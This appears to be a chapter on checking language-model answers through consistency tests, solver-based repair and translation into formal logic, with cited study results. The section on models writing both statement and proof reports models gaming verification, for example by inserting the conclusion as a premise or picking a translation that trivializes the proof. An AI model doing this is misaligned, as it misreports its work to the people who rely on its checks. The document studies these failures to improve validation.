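For some questions there is no record or rule to compare a model's answer with. If a customer asks on Tuesday whether her parcel will arrive by Friday, nobody knows yet. A checker can still put several related questions to the model and test whether the answers fit together:

- *Negation.* "Will the parcel arrive by Friday?" and "Will the parcel fail to arrive by Friday?" can't both have the answer yes.
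- *Consequence.* A parcel that arrives by Thursday has also arrived by Friday, so a yes for Thursday requires a yes for Friday.
- *Paraphrase.* "Will the parcel be here by the end of Friday?" should get the same answer as the original question.
- *Linked probabilities.* If the model answers with probabilities, those for arrival and non-arrival by Friday must add up to 1, and the figure for Thursday can't exceed the one for Friday.

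The relation between the questions has to hold exactly. "Will the parcel arrive by Friday?" and "Will the parcel arrive after Friday?" are not exact opposites, because the answer to both is no if the courier loses it. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had one language model write related questions and another judge them. The second model rejected one of 1,581 negations, but it rejected 35 of 404 lists of outcomes that were supposed to cover every possibility exactly once. The answers also have to be based on the same information. If the parcel moves between Tuesday and Wednesday, the two days' forecasts can differ without being inconsistent.

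### The betting test

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 that a parcel arrives by Friday and 0.6 that it doesn't. If each probability is a fair price for a bet that returns 1.00 when the forecast comes true, the forecaster would pay 1.20 for the two bets. Exactly one of them returns 1.00, so the forecaster loses 0.20 either way. If both probabilities were 0.4, an opponent could buy both bets from the forecaster for 0.80 and collect 1.00.

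Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) explain in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that a Dutch book exists exactly when the stated probabilities break a basic law of probability. The test therefore doesn't require knowing how the event turned out.

Stated probabilities vary a little from run to run, so a practical checker needs a measure of how serious a violation is. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the profit that a trader could guarantee against the forecaster in one standard type of prediction market. If p is the probability of an event and q the probability of its negation, then

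violation = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The violation is zero when p and q, the probabilities given to an event and its negation, add up to 1. It is 0.041 for 0.6 and 0.6, and 0.010 for 0.5 and 0.6. The researchers set the threshold for failing a check at 0.010. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 also misses a total of 1 by 0.10, but its violation is larger, at 0.057, because a forecaster who gives the event 0.89 should give its negation 0.11, eleven times the 0.01 stated.

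### Whether inconsistent forecasters are less accurate

Paleka and colleagues wanted to know whether such checks could replace measurements of accuracy when the outcome is years away. They tested forecasters built on eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini. The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

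The table lists the ten checks. The correlations compare forecasters' violations with their Brier scores, so a positive number means the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The last column gives the share of cases in which o1-mini failed the check. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for website questions and the second for news questions.

| Check | Requirement | Correlation | o1-mini failures |
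|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60, −0.36 | 58%, 52% |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 0.57, 0.13 | 56%, 53% |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51, 0.21 | 27%, 18% |
| And | P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 and at most the smaller of the two | 0.68, 0.54 | 24%, 23% |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B) and at most their sum | 0.14, −0.24 | 48%, 48% |
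| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20, 0.02 | 65%, 57% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20, 0.63 | 60%, 63% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92, 0.71 | 41%, 66% |
| Chained conditional | The same for three events | 0.78, 0.75 | 30%, 54% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20, −0.11 | 47%, 45% |
| All ten combined | | 0.62, 0.49 | |

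The conditional checks predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. The negation check predicted it on one set and pointed the wrong way on the other. With this many correlations and a small group of forecasters, some high values are likely to be luck. Stronger models also tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below the combined checks. (A second, statistical measure of inconsistency did better, at 0.85 and 0.66.)

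A forecaster can pass many of the checks without any knowledge of the events it forecasts. Paleka and colleagues point out that always answering 50% satisfies the "negation", "paraphrase" and "expected evidence" checks. By the formulas in the table, it also satisfies "consequence", "and", "or" and "and-or", for a total of seven out of ten. It fails "but" and the two conditional checks, which may partly explain why the conditional checks were the most informative.

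Even the high correlations are of limited use to a validation layer. They compare whole forecasters, so they could help a company choose between two models, but they don't show which of a model's forecasts are wrong.

### How often current models contradict themselves

The rate of inconsistency depends heavily on the kind of question. In Gu and Chen's rewording test, GPT-5.4-mini did as well as the larger GPT-5.4 on the original questions. But it got all five versions of a question right only 60.3% of the time, compared with 86.6% for GPT-5.4 and 96.9% for o4-mini, an older model built for reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini got both the original and the reworded version right 98.7% of the time when the rewording changed a sentence to the passive voice, 84.6% when it used double negation, and 72.4% when it turned "if A, then B" into "if not B, then not A".

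Open questions with a "not" in them are harder still. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and asked the negated version, "What is *not* the capital of Spain?", for which any other city is a correct answer. The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna at 52%. The six open models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it. These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because people rarely ask such questions and a model may treat the "not" as a mistake.

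The results also depend on whether the model sees the related questions together. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of future events and looked for Dutch books. With each question in a separate chat, more than half of the scenarios contained a Dutch book for almost every model and type of check. With the questions in the same chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. This may be why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already handle mutually exclusive and nested outcomes reliably. A checker is therefore more likely to find contradictions if it asks the questions in separate chats. In a shared chat, the model can fit its second answer to the first, which makes the pair consistent even if the first answer was wrong.

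Yuan and colleagues tested a more recent forecaster, GPT-5.1 with web search, on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026. The model gave separate probabilities for each event and its negation, which should sum to 1. The average squared gap between the actual sum and 1 was 0.047, or a typical gap of about 0.22. Giving both an event and its negation a probability of 0.6 would produce a gap of 0.20.

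Models also contradict themselves when a user disputes their answers. *Certainty robustness* (2026) describes a test in which the user replied "You are wrong!" to every answer, right or wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 131 correct answers to 49, because it abandoned 93 right answers and corrected only 11 wrong ones. GPT-5.2 fell from 133 to 114, and Gemini 3 Pro from 169 to 166. A validation layer that challenged each answer and kept only those the model did not change would have discarded most of Claude's right answers and few of Gemini's.

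These rates may come down, since *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites several studies in which further training made models' probabilities more coherent.

### What a conflict or an agreement proves

If a model answers yes to a question and yes to its negation, exactly one of the answers is wrong. If the two answers are compatible, both are right or both are wrong. How much an agreement is worth depends on whether the errors occur independently. Suppose the model gets each version wrong 10% of the time:

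| | Errors independent | Same error in both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 90% |
| Conflict | 18% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 10% |
| Right answers among consistent pairs | 98.8% | 90% |

In the first case, the check removes nearly all the errors but also holds back 18% of the answers. In the second, it removes no errors. A slip in reading a double negation is closer to the first case. A false belief about the world is closer to the second, as were the certification cases that Simpson and colleagues ran ten more times, getting the same wrong verdict each time.

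Gu and Chen found another kind of consistent error. When they set GPT-5.4 to reason at length, its results improved from 50% to 94% on stacked negations but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". The model wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of those 250 questions. A model that gives this answer to both a question and its negation does not contradict itself, so a check for contradictions alone would have missed many of these errors.

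A check that finds a conflict may not show where the error is. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts the chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote at 0.40, and by at least 5% at 0.50. The second can't be more likely than the first, so at least one number is wrong. The nearest consistent pair is 0.45 and 0.45. This repair improves both forecasts if the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, but if they are 0.40 and 0.30, it makes the first forecast less accurate, because that forecast was exactly right.

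Even in that case, the total squared error falls from 0.040 to 0.025. It can never rise, because the true probabilities are consistent, and moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent point never takes them further from any other consistent point. But this guarantee applies only to the total error across the related forecasts, and a customer has usually asked only one of the questions.

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generated related questions, adjusted its probabilities to be consistent across them, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. It became more consistent on the checks it used, but not reliably more accurate. Yuan and colleagues found that moving GPT-5.1's forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. They then trained a small model to revise related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each one, which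 improved the score by 9.3% and removed more than 80% of the inconsistency. Without the reasoning, the improvement was 2.7%. Averaging ten runs of the same question improved the score by 6.6%, so most of the gain in accuracy did not require comparing different questions.

### Repair by weighted constraints

A solver can resolve contradictions among yes-or-no answers by choosing which ones to reverse. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) built *BeliefBank* to do this for Macaw, a small question-answering model. The system stores each answer as a sentence marked true or false, weighted by the model's confidence. It also has rules such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail", each with a penalty for breaking it. Reversing an answer adds a penalty equal to its weight. The solver Z3 then looks for the combination of true and false labels with the lowest total penalty, a task known as weighted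 MaxSAT.

The researchers collected 2,612 rules, mainly from existing databases of general knowledge. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConCoRD, a system that doesn't need such a collection. It estimates the relations between answers with a second model, trained to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. It then scores each combination of answers by multiplying the contributions of its statements and relations, and selects the combination with the highest product. A statement with probability p contributes p / (1 − p) if the system accepts it and 1 if it doesn't. A broken relation contributes 1 − c, where c is the second model's confidence in that relation.

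Suppose a model gives "Polly is a sparrow" a probability of 0.9 and "Polly is a bird" 0.3. It therefore answers yes to the first and, with a confidence of 0.7, no to the second. The table compares the four possible combinations, with a penalty of 1.0 for breaking the rule that sparrows are birds and c = 0.95. (Both systems also adjust the balance between answers and rules on sample data, which the table leaves out.)

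| Sparrow | Bird | BeliefBank cost | ConCoRD product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No (original answers) | 1.0 | 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.7 | 9 × 0.43 = 3.86 |
| No | No | 0.9 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 | 0.43 |

Both systems reverse the less confident answer and conclude that Polly is a bird. This corrects the error if Polly is a sparrow, but if she is a pony, the model was right that she isn't a bird, and the repair makes the two answers consistent but both wrong. If the penalty for breaking the rule were below 0.7, BeliefBank would leave the contradiction in place because removing it would incur a larger penalty.

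On BeliefBank's questions about animals and plants, ConCoRD raised the F1 of the smaller of two Macaw models from 0.831 to 0.914. It also raised consistency, the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied, from 0.835 to 0.920. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced the estimated relations with the collected rules, consistency rose to 0.934, but F1 fell to 0.862.

Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) apply a similar approach to newer models in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*. Their model reads a case file, such as a set of scheduling rules, and answers about five related questions, each on whether a statement follows from the file, contradicts it or is unknown. The system translates each answer into logic, and a solver checks whether it is consistent with the file and the earlier answers. If they conflict, the solver identifies a group of answers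 that can't all be true. The model then revises its latest answer, and revises earlier ones only if that fails.

With DeepSeek-R1, the solver method raised the share of question sets answered without contradiction from 56% to 94%, but raised accuracy only from 80% to 85%. Taking the majority of 20 answers to each question gave slightly better accuracy, 86%, but left 37% of the sets inconsistent, because it settles each question separately. It also took 2.75 times as long as answering once, compared with 1.55 times for the solver method.

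A model could avoid all contradictions by answering "unknown" every time, because that answer commits it to nothing. Salla and colleagues report that the share of "unknown" answers stayed almost constant. This is hard to reconcile with the results of a simpler version of their system, which changes a conflicting answer to "unknown" without trying to repair it and made 32 more sets in every 100 consistent. With about five answers per set, changing at least one answer in each of those 32 sets should have raised the share of "unknown" answers by at least six percentage points.

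### Reasoning with the contradictions left in

Repairing a contradiction means rejecting one of the conflicting answers, sometimes on weak evidence. The alternative is to keep both and limit what can be inferred from them. In classical logic, a single contradiction lets a solver prove any statement, even one unrelated to the conflict. A paraconsistent logic changes the rules of inference so that a contradiction affects only the conclusions that depend on it.

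In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) combine such a logic with a language model that judges individual claims. They ask the model separately whether it can verify each claim and whether it can refute it. The model could neither verify nor refute "America was discovered in 1492", because the answer depends on whether one counts the indigenous peoples and the Norse. The table shows how often each outcome occurred when three leading models of the time judged answers to short factual questions.

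| | Can refute | Cannot refute |
|---|---|---|
| Can verify | 31% (contradiction) | 23% (accepted as true) |
| Cannot verify | 36% (accepted as false) | 11% (no knowledge) |

The models both verified and refuted almost a third of the claims. When Allen and colleagues broke the results down further, GPT models did so for 59% of the claims and Claude models for about 20%. A single true-or-false question about each claim would not have revealed these conflicts.

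The two-question method had an F1 of 0.74 on the claims to which it gave a definite verdict, compared with 0.66 when the same models judged every claim with a single question. But it gave no definite verdict on 42% of the claims, took nearly three times as long and used twice as many tokens. The comparison doesn't show whether withholding 42% of the verdicts in another way, such as dropping those with the lowest confidence, would have worked as well.

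Allen and colleagues prove that the logic remains sound when a language model supplies the judgments, though the judgments themselves may be false. The proof requires each claim to keep the same status throughout, so the system stores the model's first judgment and reuses it. As a result, the system does not detect cases where the model would answer differently if asked again.

In a demonstration, the researchers wrote a medical knowledge base of 228 statements and deliberately included false rules, such as one that opioids are not addictive. The system derived 712 more statements and asked GPT-4o about each. It marked 92 conflicts, including one for each of the 25 opioids, and could still reason about the other drugs. The run took 760 seconds, almost all spent waiting for the language model. GPT-4o's medical knowledge was good enough to expose the false rules, but if the model shares a mistake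 with the knowledge base, it confirms the false statement and the system marks no conflict.

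## Errors in translation between language and logic

ARc, VeriCoT and several other systems described so far pass a model's text to a solver, and it is tempting to conclude that whatever they approve is as reliable as logic. For the online shop, the argument would need four premises:

1. The formal rules match the policy that the shop means to apply.
2. The formalization of the assistant's answer is faithful.
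3. The solver correctly decides whether the answer follows from the rules.
4. The message the customer reads matches the solver's verdict.

If all four are true, and the facts about the order are right, an approved message is correct. The solver ensures only the third premise, though it does so very reliably. When it finds that a list of conditions can all hold at once, it gives values that satisfy them, and a few lines of code can confirm this by substituting the values into each condition. When it finds that they can't, it can produce a proof for a separate program to check. But the solver works only with formulas and has no access to the policy document, the assistant's sentence or the customer's screen.

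Suppose the rules are wrong for 2% of the approved answers, the formalization is wrong for 5%, and the final wording is wrong for 1%. Then up to 8% of the approved answers involve at least one of these errors, and a better solver would not lower that share. Some of those answers will still be right by luck.

### Rules that contradict each other

ARc's translation of Ryanair's refund policy shows how the first premise can fail. The document begins with a general ban, under which passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. A later part lists exceptions, including one for passengers denied boarding. As Bayless and colleagues report, ARc turned these passages into two separate rules:

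(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel)) (not isRefundEligible))

(=> (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING) isRefundEligible)

A person would read the second rule as an exception to the first, but a solver applies both at once. For a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated, the first rule denies a refund and the second grants one. The researchers tested this case with the correct answer, that the passenger is eligible. ARc returned Impossible because no situation satisfies the question's premises and both rules. This result doesn't depend on the conclusion, so ARc would also have returned Impossible for the wrong answer, "no refund."

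As with the shop's final-sale exception, the remedy is to write the exception into the condition of the rule:

(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel) (not (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING))) (not isRefundEligible))

Every other exception in the document needs the same treatment. The contradiction at least made the mistake visible. The researchers found that Impossible verdicts consistently pointed to conflicts between rules, which human reviewers could then correct. If ARc had left out the exception, only the ban would remain, so an answer that wrongly refused the refund would follow from the rules and ARc would mark it Valid.

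The translation introduced a conflict that isn't in Ryanair's document, but sometimes the document itself is inconsistent. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, looked for conflicts in the Model Spec, in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. Under one rule, the model must leave unchanged any part of a text that the user didn't ask it to change. Under another, code meant to run should normally have no syntax errors. Suppose a user submits a program with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments and wants only code in return. The model breaks one of the rules whether it fixes the error or leaves it in.

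The VeriSpec system extracts each rule in the Model Spec as a condition and a required behavior, along with any examples and exceptions that affect its meaning. This produced 405 rules, or more than 80,000 possible pairs. To avoid testing every pair, VeriSpec sorts the rules by topic into 32 groups. It compares only rules with the same level of authority, because the Model Spec already gives higher levels priority over lower ones. A language model then searches each group for conflicts. To report a conflict, it must describe a concrete situation in which both rules apply, explain why no response can satisfy both, and show that the surrounding text doesn't resolve the conflict.

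VeriSpec reported 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five by hand, at a cost of about $11 per confirmed conflict. They sent the five to OpenAI, which responded positively and began discussing them internally. Nobody knows how many conflicts the document contains, so the study can't show how many VeriSpec missed.

Xie and colleagues kept the rules in English because they expected a formal translation to lose defaults, exceptions and the differences between "may", "should" and "must". For example, "The shop may refund delivery costs" permits a refund without promising one. Translating it as "if the customer returns the item, delivery_refund is true" turns the permission into a duty. Keeping the English avoids this error, but the verdicts then come from a model-based checker, and eight of its 13 reports were wrong.

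A solver reports a contradiction the same way whether it comes from the translation or the policy, so someone has to check the document to find out which one to correct.

### Silent correction

The second premise requires a translator to preserve mistakes. This is a strange thing to ask of a language model, which in most other work is more useful if it fixes them. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, tested whether translators do preserve them, using mathematics written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They define two kinds of failure:

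- *Error induction* turns a correct statement into a false formula. In a validation layer, this leads to false rejections.
- *Silent correction* turns an incorrect statement into a true formula, which leads to false approvals.

The researchers started with 1,179 solutions that human experts had labelled free of errors, to mathematics problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. They split these into 12,784 reasoning steps, each with the earlier steps it depends on. GPT-5.2 then wrote a corrupted version of every step, with a plausible mistake such as a wrong sign or a slightly different number. Three models reviewed the corrupted steps and, on average, judged 97.8% of them to be wrong.

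Each of the eight systems under test translated both versions of a step into Lean. A separate model trained to write proofs, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, then tried to prove the translation and to prove its denial, with Lean checking any proof it found. A proof that the translation of a correct step is false reveals error induction, and a proof that the translation of a corrupted step is true reveals silent correction. The researchers combine the results into a lower bound on the share of unfaithful translations:

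lower bound = ½ × (error induction rate) + ½ × (silent correction rate) + (failure rate)

The failure rate is the share of all inputs for which the system produced no usable Lean. The other two rates each cover only half of the inputs, so the formula halves them. Suppose a system receives 100 correct steps and their 100 corrupted versions. The prover refutes 6 translations of correct steps and proves 30 translations of corrupted ones, and the system produces no usable Lean for 24 of the 200 inputs. The bound is 0.03 + 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.30, which is the 60 detected failures divided by 200.

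The true share of unfaithful translations may be higher. The prover sometimes finds no proof either way, and the formula does not count these cases as errors. A translation can also change the meaning of a step without changing whether it is true. For example, a translator that wrote "0 = 0" for every correct step and "0 = 1" for every incorrect one would get a perfect score of zero. A few corrupted steps were still true, which could make the score too high, but leaving them out changed no system's score by more than 0.01.

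Four of the systems were small models trained to translate mathematics into Lean, and all four often corrected errors silently. Goedel translated correct steps best, with the lowest rates of error induction and failure, but it also had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder of the four problem sets. It still had the best overall score, followed by StepFun, with Kimina and Herald further behind. A developer who chose by overall score would therefore pick the system most likely to silently correct an error on the harder problem sets.

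The other four systems were the general-purpose models Qwen Plus, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. All of them corrected errors less often than the specialized models, and Claude and Gemini had better overall scores than Goedel on every problem set. But the researchers told the general-purpose models not to correct mistakes and showed them an example of a false sum copied unchanged. These models are also much larger, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the instruction, the size or the absence of specialized training.

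They still made errors, as these examples show:

| Corrupted step | Translator | What it wrote | Why Lean accepts a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 54 = 118 | StepFun | A statement with the correct product, 108 | The mistake is gone |
| The line segment is 12 units long (the right length is 13) | GPT-5.2 | 12 = 12 | The line segment is gone |
| Change = amount paid + total cost | Claude Opus 4.7 | The same equation as both premise and conclusion | The conclusion repeats the premise |
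| If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right value is 45) | Kimina | The same statement, with x restricted to whole numbers | No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is impossible and entails anything |

Only StepFun corrected the error itself. The other translations kept the wrong number or operation and made the formula true by changing what surrounded it.

A validation layer can test for some of these patterns. ARc checks for impossible premises before it approves anything, which would catch a case like Kimina's. It also warns when a conclusion is true regardless of the policy, such as "12 = 12". A program can catch a case like Claude's by comparing the conclusion with each premise, though a simple comparison might miss a reworded copy.

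Error induction often occurs when the original leaves something unstated. One correct step concerned the three roots of a particular equation, but Herald's translation dropped that condition and applied the claim to any three complex numbers whose product is 1. The prover refuted the translated claim with the numbers 1, −1 and −1.

### Why training may reward repair

Cornish and colleagues suspect that silent correction is a side effect of training. Developers train specialized translators largely to produce statements that Lean can prove. If every sentence in the training data is true, a faithful translation is also provable, so a model that copies the meaning does no better in training than one that writes the nearest true statement. The two behave differently only on wrong input, which a validation layer is meant to catch.

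One result fits this explanation. The researchers repeated the test of the four specialized models with cruder corruptions, made by a program that mostly changed a number or swapped an operator. On the three harder problem sets, the share of translations that the prover could prove rose by 9 to 11 percentage points for Goedel and by at most 5 for the other three models. Cruder mistakes are probably easier for a strong model to notice and repair. The program also left some steps true, for instance by changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd", but that should have affected all four models. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without false statements and compare the results. The researchers suggest training with false statements as a remedy but haven't tried it.

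The shop could face the same problem. Suppose its assistant writes, "Your jacket arrived 40 days ago, which is within our 30-day limit, so you can have a refund." A translator with the policy in its prompt might record 30 days instead of 40, or record only that the return is within the limit. The solver would then approve the formula, and the customer would receive the original sentence. NSVIF's false approvals arose in much the same way, when GPT-4.1 altered the text it was supposed to copy.

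FaithformBench covers only mathematics, so its rates may not carry over to contracts and policies, which leave more unsaid and give a model more gaps to fill. *Know Your Limits* compared several ways of deciding what follows from real contracts. The models often relied on assumptions that the contracts didn't state, while solver-based checks were stricter and approved fewer conclusions. The most accurate method had a language model do the formal reasoning itself, without a solver, so a method can be accurate even when its reasoning isn't faithful to the text.

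### Translating there and back

Finding translation errors is easier with a correct translation to compare against, but a company rarely has one. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested a method that doesn't need one:

1. A language model translates a rule into a formula.
2. In a separate call, the model translates the formula back into English, without seeing the original rule.
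3. In a third call, the model translates the new English text into a second formula.
4. The solver Z3 tests whether the two formulas are equivalent, meaning that no situation makes one true and the other false.

If the formulas differ, a model checks the original rule and all three translations and identifies the first step that went wrong. The system redoes that step and the ones after it, then tests again, up to three times. The researchers applied this method to 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code, such as those on passing and speed limits, and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, on hunting and fishing. The table shows how often the two formulas were equivalent.

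| Rules | Translator | Before repair | After repair, GPT-5.2 locating the fault | After repair, Claude locating the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | Not tested | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | Not tested | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

GPT-5.2 was poor at locating faults. It identified the first of the three steps as faulty in 83% of its diagnoses for the traffic rules and 97% for the wildlife rules. This tendency came mostly from the prompt, which had the model examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When the researchers asked it to consider all three steps together, those figures fell to 9% for the traffic rules and 16% for the wildlife rules.

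Agreement between the formulas is limited evidence that the first translation is right, because the second formula is derived entirely from the first. If steps 2 and 3 are faithful, the two will agree even when step 1 went wrong. Suppose the shop's rule is "We refund items returned within 30 days, except final-sale items", and the first translation drops the exception. The model correctly puts this formula into English as "Items returned within 30 days qualify for a refund", then translates that sentence back into the same formula. The check passes, although the shop now appears to owe refunds on final-sale items. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such an omission. ARc avoids this weakness by starting each of its three translations from the original text, but a mistake that all three share still passes.

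Agreement between the formulas is some evidence that a translation is correct, probably because a rule that leads to an error in one step tends to lead to errors in the others. The researchers used a small separate model to compare each original rule with its English restatement. Across both codes and both translators, it classified the restatement as contradictory or unrelated for 57 of the 378 rules whose formulas agreed after repair (15%) and for 23 of the 75 whose formulas didn't (31%). This measure is rough and can count against a correct formula. If the model translates a rule correctly but then restates the formula badly in English, the restatement looks wrong and the second formula is likely to differ from the first.

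When the system repairs a translation by redoing only step 2 or step 3, the first formula, which a validation layer would use, stays the same. The rise from 44.7% to 85.3% after repair therefore doesn't mean that the formulas for 40% of the traffic rules became more faithful.

No repair method could make the formulas for 26 of the rules agree. Some of these rules needed a concept missing from the list of variables. Others had nested conditions, exceptions, or limits that depended on something else, such as a shop rule that allows 30 days for clothing and 14 for electronics. Policies contain many such rules, and a company with limited reviewer time could start with the ones that fail this test.

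### When a model writes both the statement and the proof

A model asked to both formalize a problem and prove the result could make the proof easier by changing the problem. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for this on 303 logic puzzles in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* Each puzzle gives premises in English and asks whether a conclusion is true or false, and in some puzzles the premises don't settle it. The researchers define gaming as a translation error that allows a proof a faithful translation would not. This definition depends only on the outcome, so they didn't have to establish what a model intended.

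One study tested two 2025 models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, under increasing pressure. In the first version, the models could choose their answer. In the second, they received each puzzle twice and were told once to prove the conclusion true and once to prove it false. A faithful translation into logic can't support both proofs unless the premises contradict each other. The third version added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

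Lean accepted between 87% and 99% of the outputs, but the researchers found no systematic gaming. When the requested answer didn't follow from the premises, the models usually reported failure. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reviewed 124 wrong answers that had accepted proofs and judged that 95 were based on faithful translations. The hint may have made unfaithful translations more common. They accounted for 35% of the reviewed errors with the hint and 16% without it, but these are only 17 and 12 cases.

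The researchers then had the model write the translation in one stage and prove the result in a second, without changing the translation. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 second-stage runs, typically after a first attempt had failed. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers classified, the added premise was the conclusion itself. A simple comparison of the two stages finds every added premise. A developer can also prevent them by having a program, instead of the model, insert the fixed translation into the final file.

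DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the translation in the second stage. Its mistakes were in the first stage, so the two versions matched and comparing them revealed no errors. In one puzzle, a premise was about where someone had won, and the conclusion was about winning a particular event. Proving the conclusion also required a rule connecting the event to its location. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, couldn't complete the proof and added the conclusion as a premise, though it then reported the answer as uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event, which made the proof trivial. It had already written in its reasoning that this reading would do so.

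A model used as a reviewer can miss such changes too. In another puzzle, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and Claude Opus 4.5 did not notice. Kim and colleagues therefore warn that their tests may have missed unfaithful translations, so their result is stronger evidence against frequent, obvious gaming than against subtle mistranslation.

### A short statement with a long proof

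In mathematics, people can often check the translation themselves. Amrollahi and colleagues point out that work on translating mathematics usually takes one theorem at a time, so a person can compare the formal statement with the original. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Its proof is very long, but once a proof is written in Lean, Lean checks every step. To trust the result, people only have to compare the theorem's short formal statement, and the definitions it uses, with a textbook.

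Unlike a theorem, a policy can be long to state in logic but quick to check. In the work on the Texas codes, Z3 answered every query in under a second, but describing the rules took nearly 200 terms. ARc's largest translation had well over a thousand rules. A company can pay experts to review such a translation once, much as mathematicians review the statement of a theorem. But each of the assistant's answers must also be translated, and no one can inspect thousands of these translations a day before customers see the answers.

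A short statement helps only if someone competent reads it carefully. *Ground False* reports an audit of 367 formal statements from ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics that researchers use to test translators and provers. The audit found that 204 of them (56%) were unfaithful to the original text, and 104 of those were mathematically false. ProofNet's statements are far less famous than Fermat's Last Theorem, so presumably far fewer people had compared them with their sources.

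### From the verdict to the displayed message

The fourth premise fails if the customer reads something other than what the solver found. Many systems have a language model turn the solver's output into a readable reply, and that output is easy to misread. To test whether a customer gets a refund, a checker adds the statement that the customer does not get one. The result "unsatisfiable" therefore means that the customer gets the refund, although the word may suggest the opposite.

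Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, measured how often a model reverses a verdict when nothing in the prompt encourages it to. They gave five open models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, small logic problems together with the solver's verified verdict, and asked for the conclusion. Four models always reported it correctly, while Llama 3.1 reversed it in four of 240 cases. At that rate, a shop sending 5,000 refund replies a day would send about 83 reversed conclusions, though larger models may do better and real replies are more complicated than a yes or no.

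A second checker could look for reversed conclusions, but it has to compare the right things. Suppose the solver has found that no refund is due:

- "The rules exclude a refund, so you will receive one" reports the verdict correctly and then draws the wrong conclusion. A checker that looks only at how the reply describes the verdict passes it.
- "The rules allow a refund, so you will receive one" gets both parts wrong. A checker that looks only for contradictions within the reply passes it.

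Huang and Deng prove that a checker can catch every reversed conclusion, without rejecting correct ones, only if it compares the reply's conclusion with the one that the verdict implies. The checker must therefore compute the implied conclusion first. But a program that can do this can display the conclusion itself, without needing a model to write it or a checker to inspect it. The proof assumes that the formalization is faithful and the solver's verdict is correct, so it addresses the fourth premise but not the first two.

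In the shop, the program could fill in a fixed sentence for each verdict, such as "Your item arrived 19 days ago and was not on final sale, so you can have a refund." It would take the number of days and the sale status from the formula that the solver tested. If the translation had recorded two weeks as two days, the customer might notice the wrong number in the message. A model can still write the greeting and the return instructions, as long as it doesn't restate the decision.

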